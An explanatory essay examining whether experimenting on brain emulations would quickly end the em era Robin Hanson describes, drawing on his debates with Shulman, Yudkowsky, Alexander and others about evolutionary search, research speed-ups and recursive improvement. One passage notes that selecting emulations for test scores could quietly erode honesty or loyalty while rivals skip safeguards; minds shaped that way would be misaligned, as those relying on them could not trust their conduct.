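# Would modifying brain emulations quickly end Hanson's age of em?

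## What the objection says about Hanson's em era

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy that runs on brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and the connections between them, and run a computer model that handles signals as those cells did. Hanson supposes that ems become cheap before anyone can program or train a machine to do most human jobs. He then uses ordinary economics, physics and social science to work out what sort of society would follow. The em era is the period in which ems do most of the work and have not been displaced by a more capable kind of mind.

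One objection, called the tinkering objection here, is that even if ems arrive as Hanson predicts, their era would not last. People who have human minds as computer files would experiment on them, and the experiments would soon lead to minds much better than any copied human. Ordinary ems would lose their jobs to these new minds almost as soon as they had taken the jobs of humans. If the objection is right, Hanson's chapters on em cities, clans, romance and retirement describe only a brief transition.

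### Running a mind without understanding it

Hanson's route needs three technologies, which he listed in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said a cell model only has to reproduce how a cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

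That list doesn't include a theory of how cells produce thought. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then run the program without reading its code. Hanson proposes to treat the brain the same way. The idea goes back at least to his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they learned to build human-level AI.

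The dispute arises because people could run a mind without understanding it. Until they understand it, an employer can copy a good engineer a million times but cannot build a better one. Hanson expects this limit to last through the em era because brains are complex and poorly understood, so he assumes that nobody can usefully reorganize an em beyond "a limited set of tweaks". The *Book review* (2016) on the site Bayesian Investor counts the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence among the assumptions most open to doubt.

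Emulation today is far from all this. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes whole-brain models of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, none of them fully accurate. It also describes a basic human-scale model that ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. The main barrier is a lack of experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, and nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution.

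### The em economy

Hanson's economy depends on copying ems. A firm can train one em for a job and then make as many copies as its hardware can run, so skilled labour stops being scarce and competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of that cost once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful "mind tweaks" are available. His scenario therefore includes some modification of ems from early on.

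In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson also describes ems that run anywhere from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to speed. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed.

Total output now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, perhaps faster, because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Most of this growth would come from adding ems rather than from invention, so know-how need not double when output does.

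### How short is short?

Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two of calendar time. He told MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that something else may happen after that, "I know not what". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes him as expecting the next era to differ from the em era as much as the em era differs from our own time. So a critic who says only that ems would be obsolete within two years agrees with him.

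The disagreement is about economic doublings and subjective time, meaning time as an em experiences it. Take an em at 1,000 times human speed, a "kilo-em" in Hanson's vocabulary. One calendar day gives it 1,000 subjective days, and 1,000 ÷ 365 is about 2.7 years. One calendar month gives it 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If output doubles once a month, the clocks line up like this:

| Calendar time | Subjective time for a kilo-em | Economic doublings | Growth in output |
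|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83 years | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 months | 250 years | 3 | 8 times |
| 10 months | 830 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 2 years | 2,000 years | 24 | about 17 million times |

(Hanson writes that the era may seem like "several millennia" to typical ems. At exactly 1,000 times human speed, a year or two comes to one or two.)

Hanson measures eras by how many times the economy doubles. In the opening chapters he estimates that the foraging, farming and industrial economies each doubled some seven to ten times, with each doubling taking about 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years respectively. An em economy could double ten times in ten months and then be ready to give way to something else. He admits that this pattern rests on only a few data points and that nobody understands it well. Still, by this measure an em era would be full length at ten months but barely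 begun at six weeks.

Subjective time matters because it affects whether a distinct way of life could form at all. A 45-year human career now spans three doublings of the economy, while a kilo-em could work for 83 subjective years within one doubling. Hanson concludes that the em world would feel more stable to its inhabitants than ours does to us, and that most ems would not need to retrain much during a century-long career. Even three calendar months would give kilo-ems 250 subjective years to develop customs and laws.

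The same arithmetic also supports the objection, because kilo-em researchers get 83 years of thinking done in a month, at least on work they can do entirely in software. The speed that can make an era feel immensely long to the people in it also lets their researchers end it so soon.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the tinkering objection needs four things to be true:

1. People can copy, alter, test and restore ems cheaply.
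2. Such experiments would yield much better minds, or the principles for building them.
3. This would happen within few economic doublings.
4. The new minds would displace ordinary ems.

Hanson would have trouble denying that experiments on ems would be easy to run. The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review: Age of Em*, writes that brain science today is held back by ethical limits and by the difficulty of altering a living brain without killing the patient. He thinks an em world would remove both obstacles. Researchers could run randomized trials on thousands of copies of one subject and reload any copy that died. In Hanson's own book, ems save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, and employers deal with a depressed or lovesick em by going back to a version from before the trouble began.

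The ethical obstacle to modifying ems may be greater than Alexander allows. It came up when Hanson sketched an em economy in his blog post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) and two AI researchers, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacked the sketch. Yudkowsky objected that trial and error on emulated people would involve torture and murder. Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing em, or on oneself. A law against such experiments would slow the work, but the objection that modified ems would quickly end the em era could hold even if some laboratories did not take part.

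Displacement also follows fairly directly from Hanson's economics. Shulman observed in the same debate that when ems bid against each other for scarce hardware, even a small productivity advantage lets one kind of em crowd out the rest. With wages near subsistence, the losers have nothing to fall back on. A mind that did twice the work on the same machine would take over the labour market for the same reason that Hanson's thousand best humans had. It is harder to say whether the winners would still count as ems if they began as ems and gained their advantages through modification.

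Hanson does disagree with the objection about how much the experiments would yield and how quickly. He compares the brain to tangled old code that people can run but cannot easily rewrite. He also expects other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems appear, with many doublings still to go.

Hanson told Scientific American that the age of em begins only once ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs, so working ems would exist before it begins. In the 2008 sketch, the leading project first gets a sane and cooperative em that costs too much to sell, then works to bring the cost down. If cheap computers are the last of the three technologies to arrive, laboratories might have a few slow, expensive ems for years before the era opens. Whatever they learned in those years would come before the era's first doubling, so the time it took would not count against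 the objection.

### What counts as tinkering

The word "tinkering" runs together four activities that call for very different amounts of knowledge about the brain.

One change is to make the emulation software use less computing power while leaving the mind as it was. In 2008 Hanson expected engineers to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the em stayed sane. He thought they would easily cut the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude before further reductions became difficult. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could achieve such reductions without understanding the software underneath, and that any technology able to make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed.

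Hanson has the stronger argument if the savings come from discarding needless detail. An engineer who drops some chemical process from the model only has to check that the em still behaves like the original, whereas an engineer trying to improve on the original mind has no such standard. Yudkowsky's inference holds if the savings come from reorganizing the computation itself, since that requires some understanding of what the computation does. In either case, cheaper emulation lets the same money fund more researchers, which helps the other kinds of tinkering even when it doesn't improve any mind.

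A tweak changes the mind slightly, with an effect comparable to a drug's, and needs no redesign. Hanson accepts this sort of change, but Alexander thinks it would soon go much further, with employers adjusting their workers' attention and desires. Finding a tweak may take little theory, since people found many psychiatric drugs before they could explain how the drugs worked.

Redesign means altering how the mind is put together. In 2008, Hanson expected groups to attempt "larger reorganizations" of em minds, make the easy gains first, and then run into problems that he thought, from his own experience in AI, would be "very hard to crack". The book allows that ems might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. His picture of the brain as opaque code counts most directly against redesign.

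In the remaining activity, researchers would study emulated brains, without modifying them, to build either neuromorphic AI, which borrows structures or principles from the brain without copying any one person, or de novo AI, which people program or train from scratch. Shulman asked Hanson: if you could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human, with working emulations to experiment on, could you really not build a superhuman AI in a month? That month would contain about 83 million years of labour. If cost is proportional to speed, it would also cost about as much as running a billion ems at human speed for a month, which a young em economy might not be able to afford.

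This last activity is the most awkward for Hanson, because the brain's opacity only partly protects the em era from it. Even if nobody ever managed to improve an em, ems would still lose their jobs if someone learned from studying them how to build a better mind out of different parts.

### The separate claim that ems will not come first

In his review, Alexander also says he expects de novo AI to arrive before ems do. Readers can easily mistake this for the tinkering objection, but it implies that the em era would never begin. He notes that AI researchers in surveys generally put human-level AI less than 50 years away, while Hanson puts ems about a century off. He adds that engineers tend to build a working machine before they understand the biology (the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings), and that attempts to simulate even a nematode worm had gone badly.

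That case has grown stronger since 2016. Schons writes that large language models have already surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, while the digital brains in his guide belong to worms, fish and flies. But that case concerns which technology arrives first, and the tinkering objection is about what would happen after ems arrived first, as Hanson assumes. A reader can think ems are very unlikely to come first and still think that, if they did, they would have no rivals for ten doublings.

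If brains prove very hard to understand, good cell models may take longer, and other AI may well arrive before ems, as Alexander predicts. Yet the same difficulty would also make ems harder to improve, and so would lengthen the em era if it ever began. How to classify some cases depends on timing. If scans and partial brain models lead to a powerful neuromorphic AI before the first em wakes up, ems did not come first, but if that breakthrough comes six weeks after ems take over the labour market, the em era was short.

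We also can't assume that today's pace of AI progress would carry over to Hanson's scenario. If ems arrived first, something must have held de novo AI back. It may have proved much harder than it now looks, in which case em researchers might struggle with it too. Or governments may have stopped it when it was nearly finished, which would leave the ems with an almost solved problem.

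## Whether copied brains can be improved by experiment

Em researchers could detect effects that ordinary trials miss. Suppose they want to know whether strengthening one kind of receptor helps an engineer concentrate. They load two thousand copies of the same engineer from the same saved moment, alter the receptor in half of them, and give everyone a week of work. The two groups start out differing only in the receptor, whereas volunteers in an ordinary trial also differ in genes, upbringing and last night's sleep, which hides small effects.

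Alexander's *Book review* points out that an em has no body to suffer side effects, and that researchers could apply a simulated drug to only one small region of the brain. He compares them to somebody who doesn't know HTML, the language of web pages, but can still change a page's background colour through trial and error. The comparison also shows the limit of his case, because that person still couldn't build the site. Researchers would surely find some improvements with experiments this easy to run, but whether they would find large ones depends on how brains work.

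### Object code without the source

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, posted to the extropy-chat mailing list in June 2016, Hanson (2016) thinks it would be very hard to work out a general brain from many scanned ones. He compares this to working out a general financial system from dozens of tangled, decades-old financial programs that all do similar jobs, with only their object code available. Object code is the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code programmers write. Anyone could run these programs, but they would learn very little from reading the object code.

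In the book, Hanson doubts that ems would lose any big human capacity altogether, and expects weaker inclinations instead, for art or parenting, say. The most entrenched features, such as those that humans share with most mammals, would last longest. (The book also has a section called "Fragility", but it deals with ageing: brains grow inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em can't compete with younger ones.)

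Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the mailing list, thought the comparison with software was wrong in almost every respect. He wrote that programs come in a wide variety of languages and structures, whereas ems would be minor variations on one theme. He also held that brains are modular, with parts that do separate jobs. Hanson replied that Smigrodzki didn't know whether brains are more modular than typical software, or whether all their parts use the same "language".

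Smigrodzki's evidence was the brain-machine interface, a device that reads brain signals and uses them to move a limb. With a few hundred electrodes and some software, engineers can bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and still move the limb. Em researchers could read the state of every cell, so Smigrodzki expected them to do far better. Hanson dismissed this as one datum, and he was right to discount it, because commands for movement sit near the brain's output. An engineer who can read them has learned little about how the brain does something like design a bridge.

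Smigrodzki's stronger argument was about learning. He said that a brain organizes itself, unlike the old financial programs, which people wrote line by line. A few principles, working on generic hardware and experience, produce a vast amount of detail, so he inferred that a builder would need only the principles. Hanson replied that plenty of software learns too, and that decades-old statistical programs would be just as hard to generalize without their source code. The principles might also need a lot of implementation detail before they worked.

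Genetic evidence supports Smigrodzki on the size of the brain's design. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) points out in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. He infers that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts. But even a short design can be hard to recover from the finished product. Engineers can't read most of what a large language model has learned, yet they keep improving such models because they wrote the comparatively short training program and can change it. With an em, they would have the trained result but not the program that produced it.

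Smigrodzki argued that old programs come with at best a few comments from their programmers, while whole sciences describe the brain and would have advanced tremendously before anyone made an em. Hanson's reply did not address this point. His own scenario requires accurate models of every kind of brain cell, so the people who write those models will have more to work with than raw object code.

The two men also disagreed about whether anyone could make an old em young again. Smigrodzki expected ems to keep their important memories and attitudes and flush out the accumulated "cruft". Hanson pointed to software rot, in which programs become harder to change as people keep adapting them, and said that restructuring code to reverse the rot is hard and has had limited success. If he is right, each modification makes an em harder to modify again, although researchers could avoid some of this by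 restarting from an early copy.

Hanson has sounded less doubtful about modules elsewhere. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that human brains have a lot of extra capacity and that "we can probably go far" by throwing away the modules an em's job doesn't need. In the blog's *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he expects brain code and its "descendant variations" to compete with human-written software for the same hardware. These views fit with his replies to Smigrodzki if engineers find the spare modules by trial, deleting a piece, running the em for a week, and putting the piece back if the work suffers. But the engineers would then be making ems cheaper to run without understanding them, and a critic can ask why the same method wouldn't make ems smarter.

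### Searching without understanding

Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. Ems would let people run a similar process much faster:

1. Copy an em many times and make a different random change to each copy.
2. Test all the copies.
3. Keep the ones that do best.
4. Copy those, change them again, and repeat.

This loop can work even if the code is opaque, since nobody has to know why a change helps. But opacity makes the loop inefficient, because most random changes to a working brain will do harm or nothing. The tests are also slow. An hour of puzzles mainly measures skill at puzzles, so finding out whether an em has become a better scientist means letting it do science for a while.

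Selection could also change the ems' values. If breeders select only for test scores, honesty or loyalty may fade over many rounds without anyone noticing. Breeders could give each improved generation time to study the risks of the next step, or stop once they had moderately smarter ems and put those to work on other research. Either precaution would slow the breeders down, and a rival might skip it. Each round also discards many damaged people, so the ems who volunteer would tend to be those least troubled by this, which is an undesirable trait to select for.

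The reviewer at Bayesian Investor suggests that people might get superhuman minds by tweaking emulated bonobos, and thinks this would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions. Evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one in several million years, largely by altering existing parts, so altering a working brain can produce large gains. Nobody knows whether more such gains are possible beyond the human level. Hanson's ems also start near the top of the human range (he describes them as about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists), so changes that only turn average people into brilliant ones would add little.

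### What sets the pace

The total testing time depends on the share of changes that help and on the length of each test. Suppose, for illustration, that one random change in 1,000 raises an em's productivity by 1% and the rest are useless or harmful. A laboratory would have to try about 3,000 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one that helps, since the chance that none of them helps is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05.

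Tests can also give wrong results. Suppose that helpful changes always pass and that 5% of the others pass by luck. Then about 150 unhelpful changes pass along with the three or so real improvements. Retesting only the changes that passed leaves seven or eight unhelpful ones, and another retest leaves fewer than one on average. Together, the two retests add about 5% to the work.

If a test lasts one subjective year, a laboratory with hardware for 3,000 kilo-ems finishes a round in about nine hours. It can then use the hardware freed by the failures to run the few retested ems faster. The table is for a laboratory that stays this size, on the assumption that each success adds another 1%.

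| Share of changes that help | Length of test | Calendar time per round | Productivity after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 subjective year | 9 hours | 2.1 times the original |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 subjective years | 4 days | 8% higher |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 subjective year | 1 year | almost unchanged |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 subjective years | over 10 years | almost unchanged |

In the first row, the search would transform the labour market within one economic doubling, while in the last row, the em era could end before the search produced its first 1% improvement.

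More funding can make up much of the lost time. A laboratory that doubled in size each month along with the economy would finish the third row's first round in three or four months instead of a year. Long tests need not cause much delay either, since ten subjective years would pass in about five minutes at Hanson's top speed. Tests that involve physical equipment can still be slow, because running emulations faster does not speed up chemical reactions.

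Random changes are also a poor way to start, because engineers wrote the cell models and so understand that part of an em. They could alter how every cell of a given type behaves. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the human brain has only a few hundred distinct types of cell. If there are 300 types with 50 adjustable properties each, raising and lowering each property separately would take 30,000 experiments, which the same laboratory would finish in about four days. Testing every pair of those changes would take more than 150 years, or ten to eleven months if the laboratory grew with the economy.

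The easy gains would come quickly, perhaps before the em economy had properly started, and the search would then slow sharply unless the early gains helped find bigger ones. This fits Hanson's scenario fairly well, since he assumes a thousand useful tweaks and little beyond them. But it assumes that the best changes don't need many small adjustments at once, each useless alone. If they do, an evolutionary search might find them or might get stuck, and no one has measured which is more likely in a brain.

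Brain surgery offers some indirect evidence that brains are less fragile than code that crashes at every random edit. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. Such resilience would help a breeder of emulations, because more of the altered copies would survive long enough to be tested.

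Brains' tolerance of damage doesn't imply that many alterations would improve them. A brain that works almost as well after an injury still works slightly worse. Brains evolved to withstand blows, fevers and dying cells, but an em's editor could alter things that hardly vary in nature, such as the rule by which every connection of one type strengthens with use. Recovery takes time and tends to go best in the young, whereas Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers. A breeder who tested those ems a week after an edit might discard changes that would have helped after a year of relearning.

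### Whether a brain can be copied while it stays opaque

So far, this report has granted Hanson's assumption that people could make an em without knowing how the brain works as a whole. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Hanson argues that evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the other chemistry around them. He says artificial ears and eyes already work because of this isolation. He concludes that once people can model what each cell does with its signals, they can model the whole brain, because its signal processing is just the sum of its cells' processing.

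Byrnes doubts that anyone will get there without reverse engineering, meaning working out what each part of the brain does and how. His examples show how easily a cell-by-cell modeller can miss something. When young animals suckle, certain cells in the mother's brain release the hormone oxytocin in synchronized pulses. Researchers knew exactly which behaviour they had to explain, but still took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. Part of the explanation was that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. Animals also learn to avoid a food they ate hours before getting sick, apparently through chemical changes in brain cells that last three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that cells respond only to the last few seconds would get data that made no sense.

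A modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't tell which measurement is missing. The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to support this, because biologists have long known how its 302 neurons connect and still can't reproduce all its behaviour. Ken Hayworth argues instead, in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, that simulations of the worm fail because too little is known about how its types of neurons and synapses function. The case for future uploading, he argues, assumes that decades of separate experiments will have provided this knowledge. Seung's figure of a few hundred cell types would make that job manageable. Byrnes suspects that the low-level parts are about as varied as the circuits they make up. If so, modelling the cells would be no less work than understanding the circuits.

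Byrnes has shown that an emulation project needs to know a lot about what particular circuits do, if only to recognize when a model has gone wrong, but this knowledge falls short of a theory of how a person reasons. A project could check its oxytocin cells against real ones, check the finished em against the person's memories and what their friends know of them, and still not know how to build a better physicist. So Hanson could still be right that ems would be opaque, although they would be less opaque than the object-code analogy suggests.

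But if Byrnes is entirely right, the order of events changes. On his route, people first map a human brain, then work out its learning algorithms, go back for any missing data, and only then load one person's memories and habits into the result. After the second step, they could already train a new mind that isn't a copy of anyone. Byrnes imagines one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and a single drive, to maximize a company's share price. Such a mind would be neuromorphic AI, and it could be built before the first em. If it comes first, the em era never begins, so Byrnes's argument can't show that tinkering would cut the era short.

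He does allow that if a project kept its discoveries secret, there might be ems and no other brain-like AI for "at most a couple years". He means this as a pessimistic estimate, but Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two.

### What partial brains would give away

Neuromorphic AI could also come first without anyone trying to understand the brain. A team that can emulate a whole brain could have emulated pieces of one earlier, and it would have spent years collecting scans, recordings and cell models. AI developers could take a piece that learned well, enlarge it, and use machine learning to fill in the rest. They wouldn't care whether the result still resembled a person. Participants at a 2011 AI workshop gave an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before brain emulation, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Mind uploading*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

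Some opponents of emulation research now argue that it does net harm. A finished em would at least begin with human values, they say, but most projects will get only part of the way and give other people powerful components that have no values. Defenders of brain mapping reply that a wiring diagram records what a brain has learned but contains little information about how it learns, and that AI developers can already read thousands of papers on the cortex. Others reply that partial brains would hardly speed up AI companies, which are advancing quickly without them.

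The second reply doesn't help Hanson, because ems don't come first in that case either. The first helps him only until someone tries to make a useful em. A worker who can't form new memories or learn new skills isn't worth copying a million times, so an em project has to capture the brain's rules for learning. Those are what a builder of neuromorphic AI would most want, and the project will probably have them before it can emulate a sane and complete person.

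*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) argues that emulations are a poor starting point for building superintelligence, which counts against the idea that people would reach it by improving ems. But it also argues that ems are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If that is true, an age of em could exist only before anyone built such AI.

The time others have to exploit partial brains depends partly on which of Hanson's three technologies arrives last. If scanning comes last, the first complete scan could become an em almost at once. If cell models come last, complete scans might sit in archives for years while AI companies search them for ideas.

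If ems came first in spite of all this material, brains are probably hard to learn from, which makes a quick redesign of ems less likely. This is weaker evidence against evolutionary search, which doesn't require learning how brains work and which nobody could try on a whole human mind until the first em was running.

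## How fast em researchers could build other kinds of AI

Hanson has heard critics say that another kind of AI would make ems obsolete "a few hours" after they arrived. He answered on his blog that that would take many economic doublings.

Hanson thought that, at past rates of progress, a typical branch of AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human-level ability. The economy now doubles every 15 years, so three centuries, the middle of that range, is 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, 10 doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly.

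The argument depends mostly on converting centuries into economic doublings. Hanson says that today's economy grows mainly through innovation, so output doubles only when abilities have doubled on average across all industries. If ems speed up AI research and every other field equally, human-level AI arrives in fewer years but after the same number of doublings.

Hanson then considers what might change the estimate of ten doublings. Researchers could inspect emulated brains and experiment on them, which might help AI research more than other fields. He doubts that this would even double AI research's relative pace, but if it did, the number would fall to five. The number could also rise, because an em economy can grow by making more ems. If half its growth came that way, the economy would double twice for each doubling in know-how, and ten doublings would become twenty. He also expects computer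 hardware, which drives much of AI progress, to improve more slowly than before.

Hanson gives no formula, but this one reproduces his figures:

N = R / (15 · k · f)

- N is the number of economic doublings between the start of the em era and human-level AI of another kind.
- R is the number of years of AI progress still to go, at the rate before ems.
- k is how much faster AI research speeds up than innovation in general.
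- f is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation.

| Years of AI progress left (R) | k = 1, f = 1 | k = 2, f = 1 | k = 1, f = ½ | k = 2, f = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The adjustments Hanson discusses give between 5 and 20 doublings, any of which he could call an era. With 15 years of progress left, the em era lasts about one doubling. With three years left, it lasts between three and twelve days. A much lower f could lengthen the era. If nine tenths of growth came from making more ems, 15 years of remaining progress would again give ten doublings, but three years would still give only two.

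### Three centuries in a tenth of a second

Hanson quotes a different calculation by his critics in order to attack it. They say that only about a thousand people of average ability have worked on AI at any one time so far, whereas an em economy could employ a million researchers, each 100 times as good as the average and running a million times as fast. By their calculation, research would go 100 billion times as fast (1,000 × 100 × 1,000,000), so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

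He gives four answers:

1. An em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run. A million of them would need the hardware of a trillion human-speed ems, which the economy could not spare until it had grown enormously.
2. The same trick would speed up every other field that doesn't depend heavily on slow physical processes.
3. Some researchers publish far more than others, but copies of a star, set to work on other topics when young, would not all have become stars.
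4. Most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Where people have measured it, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers.

The numbers in the critics' calculation are so large that the fourth answer doesn't settle the matter. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by 316,000 is about eight hours. The table shows that the third answer doesn't help much either.

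| How the inputs count | Time for three centuries of AI research |
|---|---|
| Number, quality and speed all count in full | 0.1 seconds |
| Number and speed count in full, quality not at all | 10 seconds |
| Square root of number × quality × speed | 8 hours |
| Square root of number × speed, no gain in quality | 3½ days |
| Square root of number only, speed in full, no gain in quality | 5 minutes |

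The last row matters because the square root may not apply to speed. Hanson says it does, or at least that doubling researchers' speed wouldn't come close to doubling useful innovation. But the measurements he cites are about the number of researchers, and nobody has ever employed sped-up ones.

There is a good reason to treat adding researchers differently from speeding them up. A thousand people working on a problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and can't build on results their colleagues haven't got yet. If the whole group runs a thousand times faster, each member can still read the others' results before starting the next piece of work. Fast researchers also run out of easy discoveries, but the figure of three centuries already allows for that.

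Hanson also argues that if innovation grew in proportion to the number of researchers, countries would be spending far too little on research, and those that spent more should grow much faster. He sees little sign that they do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country that spends little on research can still use its neighbours' discoveries.

So the reply has to rest on cost and on the equal speed-up of other fields. Cost is certainly enough to answer the critics' own example of a million researchers running at a million times human speed. Suppose the em economy starts with hardware for ten billion human-speed ems and uses 1% of it for AI research. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which takes more than 13 doublings, before that 1% could run so many researchers at that speed.

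But the critics don't need that many. In the same example, 1% of the hardware would run 100,000 kilo-ems (ems at a thousand times human speed) from the first day, and they would do 100,000 times as much work as the thousand human researchers. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the total work, AI research speeds up 316 times, and the remaining 150 years of progress take a little over three months, provided the team grows with the economy. If the square root applies only to the number of researchers, research speeds up 10 times from the larger team and 1,000 times from the ems' speed, or 10,000 times in all, and the 150 years of progress take five and a half days.

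Hanson's case now depends heavily on his second answer. An economy that doubles monthly instead of every 15 years is growing 180 times as fast. A 316-fold speed-up in AI research isn't far ahead of that, and at first it is within the factor of two that Hanson allows if all growth comes from innovation. A 10,000-fold speed-up is far ahead, unless other fields also speed up 10,000-fold. In that case, innovation alone would double the economy every 13 hours, and the economy would still double ten times in the five and a half days.

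Factories can't be rebuilt every 13 hours, so physical limits would hold the economy back. For the age of em to last Hanson's ten doublings, something would have to hold AI research back about as much. The most likely limit is computing power for experiments. A kilo-em who starts a one-day training run waits almost three subjective years for the result, and more computers have to come from the same factories that limit everybody else. How far AI research can get ahead of the economy therefore depends on how many large experiments it needs, and a good enough theorist might do without most of them.

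### When the researchers improve themselves

So far the researchers themselves haven't become any cheaper. Carl Shulman dealt with that possibility in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, his contribution to the 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later published as a book. He imagines a project whose ems have just become cheaper than the engineers who built them. From then on, the project's progress depends on how much hardware it has for running ems, and no longer on how many experts it can hire. His model is one equation:

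ds/dt = h · e(s)

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving the design of emulations.
- t is time, so ds/dt is how fast the stock grows.
- h is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which Shulman holds fixed in the short run.
- e(s) is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, given that stock of knowledge.

Better knowledge makes ems cheaper, cheaper ems mean more researchers on the same hardware, and more researchers add knowledge faster. Shulman leaves the form of e(s) open. A simple choice is e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and a measures how strongly knowledge pays off: 1% more knowledge lets the same hardware run about a% more researchers. Write s₀ for the knowledge at the start. There are three cases:

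- If a is below 1, s = [s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·c·h·t]^(1/(1−a)). Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If a is exactly 1, s = s₀·exp(c·h·t), and knowledge doubles at a steady pace.
- If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and s becomes infinite at t = s₀^(1−a) / ((a−1)·c·h). Real hardware has limits, so the equation would stop applying before then.

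For the table, suppose that the project's first ems, with no gain in efficiency, would take a month to double its stock of knowledge.

| a | Knowledge doubles after | Knowledge grows 1,000-fold after | 1,000-fold with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 days | about 5 years | about 6 months |
| 1 | 21 days | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 | 18 days | 2 months | 6 days |

Hardware appears in these solutions only as h·t, so ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner and changes nothing else. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on a. Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, and that ten times more hardware would bring "an immediate explosion". He is right if he meant doubling at a particular pace. But if "steady" means only that the doubling time is constant, growth stays steady with more hardware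 and just gets faster.

Faster research may be enough to end the em era. Suppose the project's human staff had put in 50,000 researcher-years before a government took it over and supplied hardware for ten million ems, which is roughly what Shulman expects a state to do. The ems would match all the earlier work in under two days. Even if *a* is 0.5, so that growth keeps slowing, knowledge would grow 1,000-fold in less than four months, and the same hardware would run about 32 times as many researchers.

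Hanson's square-root rule makes an explosion harder to get. If progress depends on the square root of research effort, the equation becomes ds/dt = √(h·e), growth explodes only when a is above 2, and a hundred times the hardware speeds up progress only tenfold. Hanson also expects efficiency gains to soon become hard to find. In the equation, this would mean that a falls as s rises.

Nobody can measure a for ems, but AI companies now have a similar loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers whether this loop would speed up over time with computing power held fixed (Shulman's fixed h). He notes that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power. He takes this to rule out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, though they might still slow progress later.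 Davidson thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would keep accelerating.

Shulman's e(s) measures how efficiently the project runs ems, not how close anyone is to building a different kind of AI. A 32-fold gain in efficiency brings that AI nearer by supplying 32 times as many researchers, who under the square-root rule would together make progress between five and six times as fast as the original team.

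### Why the project would not just sell ems

The project may not put all these ems to work on research, because an em doing research can't also earn a salary. Its real cost is that lost salary, even if the hardware is cheap. Like any firm, the project has to choose between selling its product and investing in a better one.

Shulman argues that the return on improving em software grows with a project's hardware, because each improvement applies to every em the project runs. A 10% gain in efficiency is worth 100 extra workers to a project with a thousand ems and a million extra workers to a project with ten million. He also thinks the project could earn money while doing research. It could sell music, games and books made by fast ems online, pay its hardware bills and spend the rest on research. Or it could ask a few dozen billionaires for time on their server farms. The case for investing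 in better software is strong while the gains last, but every rival with a lot of hardware would have the same reason to invest.

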